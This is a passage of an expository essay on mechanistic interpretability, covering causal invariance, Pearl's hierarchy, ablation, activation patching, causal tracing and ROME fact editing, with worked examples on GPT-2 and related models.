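# Can interpretability methods support reliable causal laws of neural network behaviour?

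## What a causal law of a neural network would be

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by finding the parts inside it that are responsible and how they affect one another. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the outputs are good. No programmer writes down the method a trained network uses to answer a question, so researchers have to look for it afterwards, much as biologists study an organism they did not design. Their great advantage over biologists is that they can read any number the network computes, overwrite it, and let the rest of the computation run to see what changes.

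They use such experiments to support causal claims, for example that one component makes the model answer correctly or that another makes it refuse. Such a claim is most valuable if it also holds for untested prompts and models. Whether it does is largely an empirical question, but it also depends on what counts as a causal law of a neural network.

### From "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris"

Much of the research concerns language models. A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a reasonably capable model assigns a high probability to "Paris".

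*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the arithmetic of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The model splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, so each token position carries a running total called the residual stream. An activation is any number or list of numbers that the network computes along the way. Activations change with the prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training.

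Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head calculates proportions for that position and all earlier ones, and mixes their vectors in those proportions. It then transforms the mixture and adds the result to the vector at the current position. For example, if a head at the word "in" gives "Tower" almost all of the mixture, it copies information about the tower to the position where the model must produce the answer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is still a standard test subject, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, according to *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023).

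Each layer also contains a feedforward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Each of its units, called neurons, takes a weighted sum of the numbers at that position, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, and uses the result to scale its own fixed vector. The block sums these scaled vectors and adds the total to the stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix. That yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. Since every component acts on the stream by addition, the score for "Paris" comes apart into a sum:

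score for "Paris" = share from the last token's starting vector + shares from all attention heads + shares from all MLPs

These shares count only direct contributions. A head in layer 3 may contribute nothing to the sum directly and still be indispensable, because a head in layer 9 depends on the layer 3 head's output.

*Attention Satisfies* (2023) summarises a proposed account of how such facts reach the output, in which MLPs retrieve information at the subject's tokens (for "LeBron James", that he plays basketball) and attention then carries it to the last token. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) divides the attention heads involved by where they attend. Subject heads respond to the subject and extract its attributes whether or not the prompt asks for them. Relation heads respond to the kind of question and raise the scores of many answers of the right kind. Mixed heads do both. On this account,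 "Paris" scores higher than "iron" and "Rome" because subject heads raise it as a fact about the tower and relation heads raise it as the name of a place.

A model's answer can be readable well before its last layer. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) includes a readout of a Ministral model on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The method applies the model's final scoring step to the vectors of earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there. At the word "in", "Paris" already ranks first at layer 23 of a readout that runs to layer 34. Such readouts cannot show whether the later layers use that information.

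### Complete access and incomplete understanding

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe mechanistic interpretability as a peculiar science. Its observations are exact, its experiments repeat perfectly, and a researcher can intervene anywhere in the network, at any step, to any precision. They compare this to a physicist who has perfect knowledge of the fundamental particles and can measure and move each atom at will. Yet the system as a whole remains hard to understand.

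*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an Anthropic demonstration of what access to a model's internals allows. Researchers found a pattern of activation in Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared when an image, or text in any of several languages, referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. They then fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

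A neural network's weights and arithmetic together form a set of equations that fix its output for every input. These equations also answer causal questions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) observes that anyone who has a system's actual mechanisms can obtain any causal fact about it by simulation, and a neural network is about as clear a case of this as exists. For example, to find out what would happen to "Paris" if head 7 in layer 9 output zero, one can set its output to zero and run the model. This much access can make it seem that we already have the causal laws.

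But this procedure gives only one answer per run. With a vocabulary of fifty thousand tokens, there are about 10^47 possible prompts of ten tokens, and the equations offer no way to cover them without computing each one separately. The equations are also written in the wrong terms. Someone who wants to know when a model will give the wrong location for a landmark gets millions or billions of weights, none of which is obviously related to landmarks. Millière and Buckner (2024) therefore argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* that a complete mathematical description of a language model would not, on its own, help explain its behaviour in a specific context.

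Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the missing requirement in terms of compression. An equation and a starting state can reproduce a book's worth of a pendulum's recorded positions, and understanding the equation is a large part of understanding the pendulum. They concede that compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original. Researchers want a short statement, in terms a person can work with, that correctly predicts new cases.

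There may be no causal law to find for a given behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the contrary view, that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, as a conjecture on which the whole field depends. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that several decompositions of a network, at different levels, can be legitimate, and that researchers should judge each by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This standard is sensible, but it makes it more important to state exactly what each decomposition predicts.

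### Laws that hold within limits

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, proposed that a generalisation explains if it is invariant. An invariant generalisation relates changes in one variable to changes in another, and continues to hold under at least some interventions on those variables. Philosophers had long held that every scientific explanation needs a law, meaning a generalisation without exceptions. But generalisations in biology and economics explain things even though they have exceptions and apply to limited domains.

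Woodward's examples show the difference. If every coin in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day is a dime, that generalization would still hold under many changes elsewhere in the world, such as to the position of Mars. But it would fail if someone put a penny in the pocket, because the penny would not become a dime. A falling barometer precedes storms, but only because air pressure causes both. If the needle were fixed at randomly chosen settings, its correlation with storms would disappear. The ideal gas law does hold under this kind of intervention. When a gas is heated at constant volume, its pressure rises as the law predicts.

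An intervention on a variable, in Woodward's sense, must change that variable, and the change must be due entirely to the intervention. The intervention must affect the outcome only through that variable and must not be correlated with the outcome's other causes. When a researcher overwrites an activation with a chosen number, its value no longer depends on the prompt. The conditions are easy to meet if the variable is just that activation, but researchers usually care about something like "which landmark the prompt is about". The activations at "Tower" may also carry the prompt's language, its grammar or the position of the word. If a researcher overwrites them all, the output may change for any of these reasons, so the experiment is not a clean intervention on the landmark.

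Invariance also comes in degrees. Woodward borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who imagined measuring how a car's top speed on a flat, dry road depends on the position of the gas pedal. The resulting table describes a real causal relation and is good enough for driving at a chosen speed. But it fails on a hill, in a headwind, after a tune-up, or if someone stamps on the pedal hard enough to break it. The engineering principles behind the engine hold in all these cases. Woodward counts one generalisation as more invariant than another if it holds under every change the other does, and under some that the other doesn't. By this test, the van der Waals equation is more invariant than the ideal gas law. Many pairs can't be compared this way, and ranking them depends on which changes matter to the science in question.

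In the sense that suits neural networks, a causal law is a stated regularity about what a network does when its inputs or internal states change, together with the conditions under which the regularity holds. Its range of invariance consists of those conditions and the changes under which it still holds. One candidate might be that, in a particular model, for prompts of the form "X is in", replacing the activations at the last token of X with those from a prompt about another landmark makes the model name the other landmark's city. Exceptions outside the stated range would not refute this law. The Golden Gate result also needs a stated range, because the experiment set a feature to ten times its normal maximum and may reveal little about what the feature does at ordinary values.

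Such a regularity can help to explain an event by its causes, but it doesn't explain why the regularity itself holds. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, illustrate this distinction with a balloon that popped while Anna was heating it with a hair dryer. The gas law helps to explain why the balloon popped, because it connects the heat to the bursting. The same law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, since it only restates that fact in mathematical form. Explaining the expansion requires an account of the molecules, which can omit some details but must give some real information about the parts and how they produce the effect. This distinction is better than Millière and Buckner's, which credits only mechanistic explanations, and not law-based ones, with showing how to manipulate a phenomenon. That seems too strong, because Haavelmo's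 table is a regularity and people can use it to control the car.

The same goes for the landmark regularity. If a model outputs "Rome" after a researcher has swapped in activations from a prompt about the Colosseum, the regularity explains why the answer changed but not why the swap works. Explaining that would require tracing the heads and MLPs that use those activations. This deeper account is useful even to someone who only cares about prediction. A driver who has only the pedal table cannot foresee how a hill will change it, but one who knows the engine can.

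### Three levels of causal question

Evidence about a network varies in strength, and researchers usually sort it using three levels of question distinguished by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. From lowest to highest, they are: association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if someone changes something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in this very case if something had been different). Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all causal systems, in a precise mathematical sense, data from a lower level leave questions at a higher level open, however much of that data is collected.

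A researcher looking for associations might find that, across a thousand prompts about landmarks, a simple classifier can identify the right city from the activations at the landmark's last token. This shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare it to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but that would hardly mean the pond uses the word.

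An interventional question is about how a model's answers change, on average over a set of prompts, when a researcher overwrites the activations. If the answers change from "Paris" to other cities, the activations affect the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets strict limits on what can be concluded from such a result, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. The paper allows the conclusion that intervening at a certain place changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will extend to new attempts to get round it.

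Counterfactual questions concern a single case. If the model has just written "Paris", for example, would it still have done so on this occasion with different activations at "Tower"? Language models usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities, which complicates the question. Suppose changing the activations lowers the probability of "Paris" from 90% to 60%. Running the model again involves a new random draw, so the new output does not show what the original draw would have produced.

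Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, found a way round this. They describe sampling as adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this matches the model's probabilities exactly. One can then infer random numbers that fit the text the model actually wrote, keep them fixed, and rerun the model with the intervention in place. They found that common interventions had unintended side effects; some that targeted gender also altered unrelated completions. The results depend on the choice of sampling model, because two sampling models can give the same probabilities under every intervention and still imply different texts in a particular case.

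Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. But a neural network's scores involve no chance, so for one prompt and one specified activation, a researcher can change the activation and rerun the model to see how the scores would have differed, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. Claims about a concept, such as "had the model placed the tower in Rome", are harder to verify because someone has to decide which activations carry the concept and what should stay fixed while they change. Even a perfect answer covers only one run, as Joshi and colleagues also stress. In most sciences the single-case counterfactual is the hardest thing to establish, but for neural networks it can be easier than showing that the result holds in other cases.

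### Four tests of reliability

"Anywhere else" can mean several things, and a regularity may hold in one sense and fail in another. The most familiar check is on new inputs. The model might behave as the landmark regularity predicts on fifty prompts of the form "X is in", but not on "Where would a visitor find the Eiffel Tower?" Joshi and colleagues cite work in which edits to a model stopped working when the researchers rephrased the prompt. A regularity that depends on one sentence template may still be genuine, but its range is small, and any statement of it should include the template.

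A regularity should also hold under different kinds of intervention. To remove a head's contribution, a researcher can replace its output with zero, with its average over many prompts, or with its value on another prompt. If the model's answer changes under only one of these replacements, the finding is about that replacement and may not show what the head normally does.

A law's scope could also include other trained copies and sizes of the model. Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes describing one particular model from making claims about models in general, and notes that general claims require deciding what counts as "the same" component in different models. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so "layer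 9, head 7" means nothing in another network. Trott suggests looking for heads that have the same function, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, connect to similar partners, or occupy a similar region among the weights. A law about a single trained network is still a law in Woodward's sense, as the pedal table is for a single car, but it stops being useful when the developer releases the next version.

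The remaining test is whether the regularity holds under other reasonable choices of analysis, such as which prompts to keep, how finely to divide the network into parts, where to set the threshold for an effect, and how to measure it. The choice of measure alone can reverse a conclusion. For example, if "Paris" and "Rome" are the only plausible answers and removing a head cuts the margin, the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", from 10 to 5, the probability of "Paris" falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%. An analyst who measures probability will report that the head hardly matters, while one who measures the margin will report that removing the head halved it.

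## What ablation, patching and causal tracing measure

A result can depend on the measure, and it can depend just as much on what the researcher puts in place of the activation. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give a formula that covers most experiments in this field:

effect = measure in the normal run − measure when the activation is set to a replacement value

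Different replacement values answer different causal questions, and many disagreements about whether a component "matters" come down to which question someone asked.

### Removing a component

Researchers call it ablation when they replace a component's output in order to remove its contribution. Zero ablation substitutes zero. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts. Resampling ablation substitutes its output on another prompt drawn from that set, usually repeating this for several draws and averaging the results. If a is the component's normal output, and everything else in the network works as usual, the effects on the margin are:

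zero ablation: margin(a) − margin(0)

mean ablation: margin(a) − margin(average a)

resampling ablation: margin(a) − average of margin(a′), where a′ is the output on another prompt

Suppose a component outputs 2.5, give or take 0.1, on every prompt, and its output is added directly to the margin. On one prompt it adds 2.6 and the rest of the network adds 1.4, so the margin is 4.0.

| Replacement | New output | New margin | Measured effect |
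|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Average over prompts | 2.5 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Value from one other prompt | 2.4 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

This component provides most of the margin under zero ablation and almost none of it under mean ablation. Both results are correct because zero ablation measures how much lower the margin would be if the component supplied nothing, while mean ablation measures how much the margin depends on the difference between this prompt and a typical one. A component that adds 2.5 in favour of "Paris" whatever the prompt is a fixed bias, so it can't explain why the model answers "Paris" to one question and "Rome" to another.

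A second component might output +2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half. Its average output is zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation both measure an effect of size 2. The constant component therefore ranks above this one under zero ablation but far below it under mean ablation.

Resampling and mean ablation both keep the constant part of the output, and in the table's example they would agree after enough draws, because the output is simply added into the margin. They can differ when later parts of the network are nonlinear. If a later component responds to the size of the ±2 signal but not its sign, resampling always gives it a signal of size 2. Mean ablation gives it zero, which it never receives in normal operation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, favours resampling for this kind of reason, namely that it changes the distribution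 of the data less. Experiments on trained models are needed to determine how much damage unnatural activations do in practice.

### Patching one run into another

Ablating an activation disturbs all the information it carries, such as the prompt's language and the landmark it mentions. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching instead in most situations, because a researcher can change one of these features and hold the others fixed by copying in an activation from a run on a carefully chosen second prompt.

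Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

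They then express the result as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

restored share = (patched margin − corrupted margin) / (clean margin − corrupted margin)

If the margin for "Paris" over "Rome" is 5 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run, the component restores 4.5 of the 9 points lost, or half. The researcher repeats the patched run for every component of interest and looks for large values.

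The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. In Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where the model processes the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where it processes the language. Patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel's country and one about Joe Biden's will find components that distinguish the two leaders but miss any component that prepares the model to name a country, even an essential one, because that component does the same thing in both runs. A causal law based on a patching result therefore has to specify the difference between the two prompts.

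Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether this disrupts the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and call the restoration of clean values denoising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer when everything else is corrupted, whereas noising tests whether it is necessary when everything else is intact.

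Their illustration uses two components, A and B, that feed a third, C, and only C directly affects the output. In the clean run A and B are both on, and in the corrupted run both are off. C may be an AND gate, which needs both inputs, or an OR gate, which needs only one.

| Intervention | If C needs A and B | If C needs A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run | No effect, because B is still off | The answer comes back |
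| Corrupt A in the clean run | The answer breaks | No effect, because B is still on |

Anyone who only restores components will conclude that A is irrelevant in the AND circuit, and anyone who only corrupts them will conclude the same in the OR circuit. In real transformers, a later head that depends on an earlier one behaves somewhat like an AND gate, and backup heads, which take over when another head fails, behave like an OR gate. This self-repair is usually partial, so it reduces the effect of ablating a head without eliminating it. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts, wrongly states that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. In the AND circuit, restoring A leaves the output unchanged even though A carries relevant information.

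A component can be sufficient in this sense even if the behaviour also depends on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it detects both words there. If both words are corrupted, restoring the neuron's clean output is enough to recover the answer, because that output already includes the effect of the head. Restoring only the head's output fails, since the neuron also needs "Peace". Corrupting either component's output in a clean run breaks the answer, so both are necessary, but someone who ran only the restoring experiment would attribute the whole behaviour to the neuron.

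### Following a single connection

When a researcher patches a component, every later component that reads from it can change too. Path patching confines the change to one route. Because components read from the residual stream, which is a sum, the researcher can alter what one receiver gets from one sender:

new input to B = normal input to B − A's normal output + A's output on the other prompt

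The researcher recomputes B from this input and passes its new output on, while all other components continue to receive A's normal output.

Path patching can distinguish explanations that give the same result under ordinary patching. Suppose corrupting A lowers the margin by 3. If A works entirely through B, corrupting only the path from A to B also lowers it by 3. But if A raises the margin by 2 directly and by 1 through B, corrupting that path lowers it by only 1. To predict the effect of changing B, we need to know which explanation is true.

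That kind of prediction also requires knowing how components interact, which patching one component at a time can't show. Suppose the margin equals A × B, where A and B are each 1 in the clean run and 0 when corrupted. Corrupting either one alone takes the margin from 1 to 0. The same would happen if the margin were A + B − 1. The researcher can distinguish the two mechanisms only by corrupting both A and B, which gives a margin of 0 in the first case and −1 in the second.

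Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out how general this problem is across all mechanisms that a polynomial of degree three or less could describe. For idealised components whose outputs depend linearly on one another, they prove that patching one component at a time can't detect 30.0% of the dimensions of this class when there are two components, and 71.4% when there are five. In 185 recorded runs from GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, patching one at a time had at least some sensitivity to all of these mechanisms, but it was often a weak test. In 171 of the runs, the interaction they expected it to miss was more than ten times larger, in mean square, on the states they reached by patching both components.

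They also tested directly whether one component's effect survives a change in another:

change in B's effect = effect of patching B when A has been changed − effect of patching B when A is clean

Kadu and colleagues chose two connected attention heads from a much-studied circuit in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say produces a given behaviour. This one performs indirect object identification, so after "Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". When they changed the earlier head and held the later head's output fixed in both comparisons, the later head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. A replication on 24 new prompts also met the size criteria they had registered in advance. They treat the result as exploratory, but for this pair it supports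 reusing the single-head measurement.

### Estimating many patches at once

Patching needs a separate run for each component. That is easy for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and slow for every neuron at every position in a large model. Attribution patching replaces the extra runs with an estimate based on slopes:

estimated effect = (replacement activation − current activation) × slope of the margin with respect to the activation

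When the activation is a list of numbers, one multiplies the change in each entry by its slope and adds up the products. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes these slopes, or gradients, for every activation in the network in a single backward pass. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass therefore give an estimate for every component.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a linear approximation of activation patching. It assumes that the margin keeps changing at its current rate until the activation reaches its replacement value. If the margin equals the square of an activation, for example, and a patch raises that activation from 0 to 2, the method predicts no effect because the slope at 0 is zero, but the margin rises by 4. If the patch instead lowers the activation from 2 to 0, the method predicts a fall of 8, when the true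 fall is 4. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such approximations for speeding up a search through a large model. A claim about a specific component should rest on the real patch, which takes one run.

### How corruption and measurement change the result

Zhang and Nanda tested how much these choices matter by repeating well-known experiments with different settings. One choice was how to corrupt the prompt. A researcher can replace the key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", or add large random numbers (Gaussian noise) to the vectors of the key tokens. Gaussian noise needs no matching prompt but gives the model an input unlike any it was trained on.

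They compared noise with swapped words on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with swapped words. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, and on some arithmetic problems in another model, GPT-J, the swapped prompts gave the sharper peak.

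Results on the indirect object task hint at the cause. In the circuit found by earlier researchers, "name mover" heads attend to a name and copy it to the output, and "S-inhibition" heads largely control which name they attend to. On ordinary prompts, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda swapped names, the pattern was the same with the two people's roles reversed. When they added noise, the name movers split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered the whole margin after a name swap (a share of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise had apparently removed the information about the names and also disrupted the mechanism that would have used it. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it is a good reason to prefer swapped words where a suitable pair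 exists.

The choice of measure also affected the results. Under noise, the effects of restoring MLPs at the subject's last token added up to 1.74 times the total for its middle tokens when measured in probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by the margin. Which part of the subject had the larger total therefore depended on the measure. With swapped words, the last token had the larger total on both measures, at 4.33 times the middle tokens' total in probability and 1.22 times in margin.

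Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two "negative name movers", heads that lower the score of the correct name. After a name swap, the probability of the original answer was already about 3%, so restoring a harmful head could reduce it by at most three percentage points. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean, which here required a drop of 2.7 points. One of the two heads did not reach this threshold. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.05%, and they could detect neither head from the probability but could still detect them from the margin.

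They recommend the margin. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most, but warn that it can give a false positive. The corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a high score, so a patch that only damages the model can lower that score and improve the margin without raising the right answer's score. Looking at the two scores separately reveals when this has happened.

Even the choice of which word to corrupt changed what they found. Their search missed most of the name movers when they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name ("John" in the example above), but almost every version of the method found all three when they corrupted the two names at their first mentions. A reader who saw only the list of heads detected by the first search would have had no sign that most of the heads writing the answer were missing.

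### Causal tracing and the location of facts

The factual-recall experiments go back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced causal tracing. Causal tracing is a form of patching in which the researcher corrupts the input with noise, then restores clean activations one place at a time to see which recover the answer. Meng and colleagues wanted to know where a language model stores its facts. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers. The model is tiny by 2026 standards and the numbers below are mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use the reasoning.

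They collected 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (Seattle), and ran each of them in three ways. In the clean run, they saved every activation. In the corrupted run, they added noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors, and repeated this with ten different samples of noise. In the restored run, they used the same noisy subject but reset one activation, at one token and one layer, to its clean value. They then calculated two quantities from the probability of the correct answer:

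total effect = probability in the clean run − probability in the corrupted run

indirect effect = probability in the restored run − probability in the corrupted run

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability the model assigns to the right answer, and the indirect effect is how much restoring a single activation in the corrupted run raises it. On average, that probability was 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

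Restoring the residual stream had large effects in two regions. One was the last layers at the last token of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject ("Needle"), where the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15. Restoring that one vector therefore repaired nearly half of the damage on average.

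To find out what produced this second peak, they restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLPs' effect peaked at 6.6 points, for a block of layers centred on layer 17, against 1.6 points for attention. They also restored the residual stream while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, though restoring higher layers still did. So the early activations apparently acted through the MLPs in the middle layers.

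They inferred from this that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, building up the result over several layers, and that attention in later layers then carries it to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well.

The evidence for the general region is fairly good. Similar patterns appeared in GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, although the effects peaked at different layers. The last token of the subject wasn't always decisive. For "Mitsubishi Electric" the model relied on "Mitsubishi", and for "Windows Media Player" on "Windows". The evidence for a precise layer is weaker. Because the MLP results came from blocks of ten layers, a peak "at layer 17" is the combined effect of layers 13 to 22. Zhang and Nanda later restored MLPs one at a time in the same model and found only a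 weak peak. For blocks of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects.

Causal tracing also tests activations, whereas Meng and colleagues wanted to know where facts are stored. Stored facts must be in the weights, because an activation exists only while the model processes a prompt. Restoring an activation can show that it carries usable information about the Space Needle at that moment, but weights elsewhere in the model might have put the information there.

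Meng and colleagues therefore tested the weights directly with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats a matrix in one MLP as a lookup table, in which a representation of the subject retrieves facts about it. It changes the matrix so that the chosen subject retrieves a new fact, such as the Space Needle being in Paris, while changing other entries as little as possible. Across 7,500 test cases in GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on essentially all of the original prompts and on 96.4% of rephrased ones. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best around layer 18, close to where the effect measured by causal tracing had peaked. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation of their account.

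### Whether tracing shows where to edit a fact

On average over many facts, the middle layers showed large tracing effects and edits there worked well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether this agreement between tracing and editing also held for individual facts. If tracing finds the fact about the Space Needle's location in layer 5 and another fact in layer 18, an edit at layer 5 should work better for the Space Needle fact than for the other.

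They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, restoring five MLP layers at a time. Many facts peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method had edited, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by how far it moved the probability of the false answer towards 1:

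rewrite score = (probability after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

At layer 6, the default layer for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

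These figures are weaker evidence against causal tracing than they look, because ROME's scores varied too little between facts for tracing to predict much. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also scored the edits on rephrased prompts, where results varied much more. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of that variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. The uniformly high rewrite scores therefore can't fully explain why tracing predicted edit success so poorly.

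In case inserting a false fact was the wrong test, they also tried four other editing problems, each with four editing methods: making the model give the answer it gave to the noisy prompt, erasing a fact, strengthening a fact, and making the model produce the right answer even when the subject was noisy. Tracing explained the most additional variance in the noisy-subject problem, which closely resembles tracing itself, but even there it added at most 3.2 percentage points. The results were much the same in GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, with zero ablation in place of tracing, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

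Hase and colleagues suggest, without rejecting the tracing results, that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to. Since information builds up gradually in the residual stream, an edit at one layer may override what other layers have added. On this view, tracing shows where the model carries a fact during a run, which can differ from where an edit can change the answer. This fits well with Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP could hold any fact. If the conjecture is right, a successful edit at a layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there before.

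Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found an example of that last problem. Earlier researchers had selected 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-weight model because their activations best distinguished true from false answers, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each head's output. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that the same treatment worked much worse on random sets of 16 heads. Then they used training to find the best edit for each set. The edits to the selected heads now worked about as well as training across all of the heads, but the edits to random heads often did too. They also tried 24 single heads at random. Five were as effective, and none of those five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The original comparison showed that one method of editing suited the selected heads,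 which is not enough to show that the model represents truth there.

Guo and colleagues gave a more hopeful reply, arguing that the problem is choosing components only by their effect on the output. That may favour components that extract and format an answer over those that look it up. They edited facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using ordinary training restricted to chosen components. In some versions they chose the components by causal tracing or attribution patching, and in another they chose the MLP layers that seemed to look up the fact. These were, for example, the layers where a simple classifier's accuracy at predicting an athlete's sport from the activations rose fastest.

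Guo and colleagues found that editing components chosen by their effect on the output often did no better than training the whole model. Edits to the lookup layers held up better when they asked the question in multiple-choice form. These edits were also harder to reverse. When they retrained the model on half of the original facts, less of the other half returned. Editing the lookup layers also worked better than editing randomly chosen MLPs, so the advantage doesn't come simply from editing MLPs. The result is compatible with that of Hase and colleagues, who tested a different way of locating facts. It suggests that knowing what a component does can be useful for control even if knowing the size of its effect on the output is not.

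Recent work gives further reason for caution about tracing a fact to a single layer, because the result can depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports tracing the Eiffel Tower fact to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. If tracing found where the model stores the fact, rephrasing the prompt shouldn't change the layer. Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), for example, reports tracing facts in six models and editing the block of neighbouring layers with the largest total effect in each. Choosing a block from average effects at least makes a weaker claim than choosing a single layer for one fact.

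How well tracing predicts where edits will work seems to depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing in two models that write by filling in masked tokens, rather than from left to right as GPT models do. In LLaDA, the layers with large tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked well in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. The LLaDA correlation compares layers, while those of Hase and colleagues compared facts within a layer, so the two results don't conflict. Two other ways of locating the facts in Dream agreed closely with tracing, so a fault in the tracing probably doesn't explain the mismatch. The researchers chose where to edit by testing which edits worked across positions and layers.

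## Theorems on when a network carries out an algorithm

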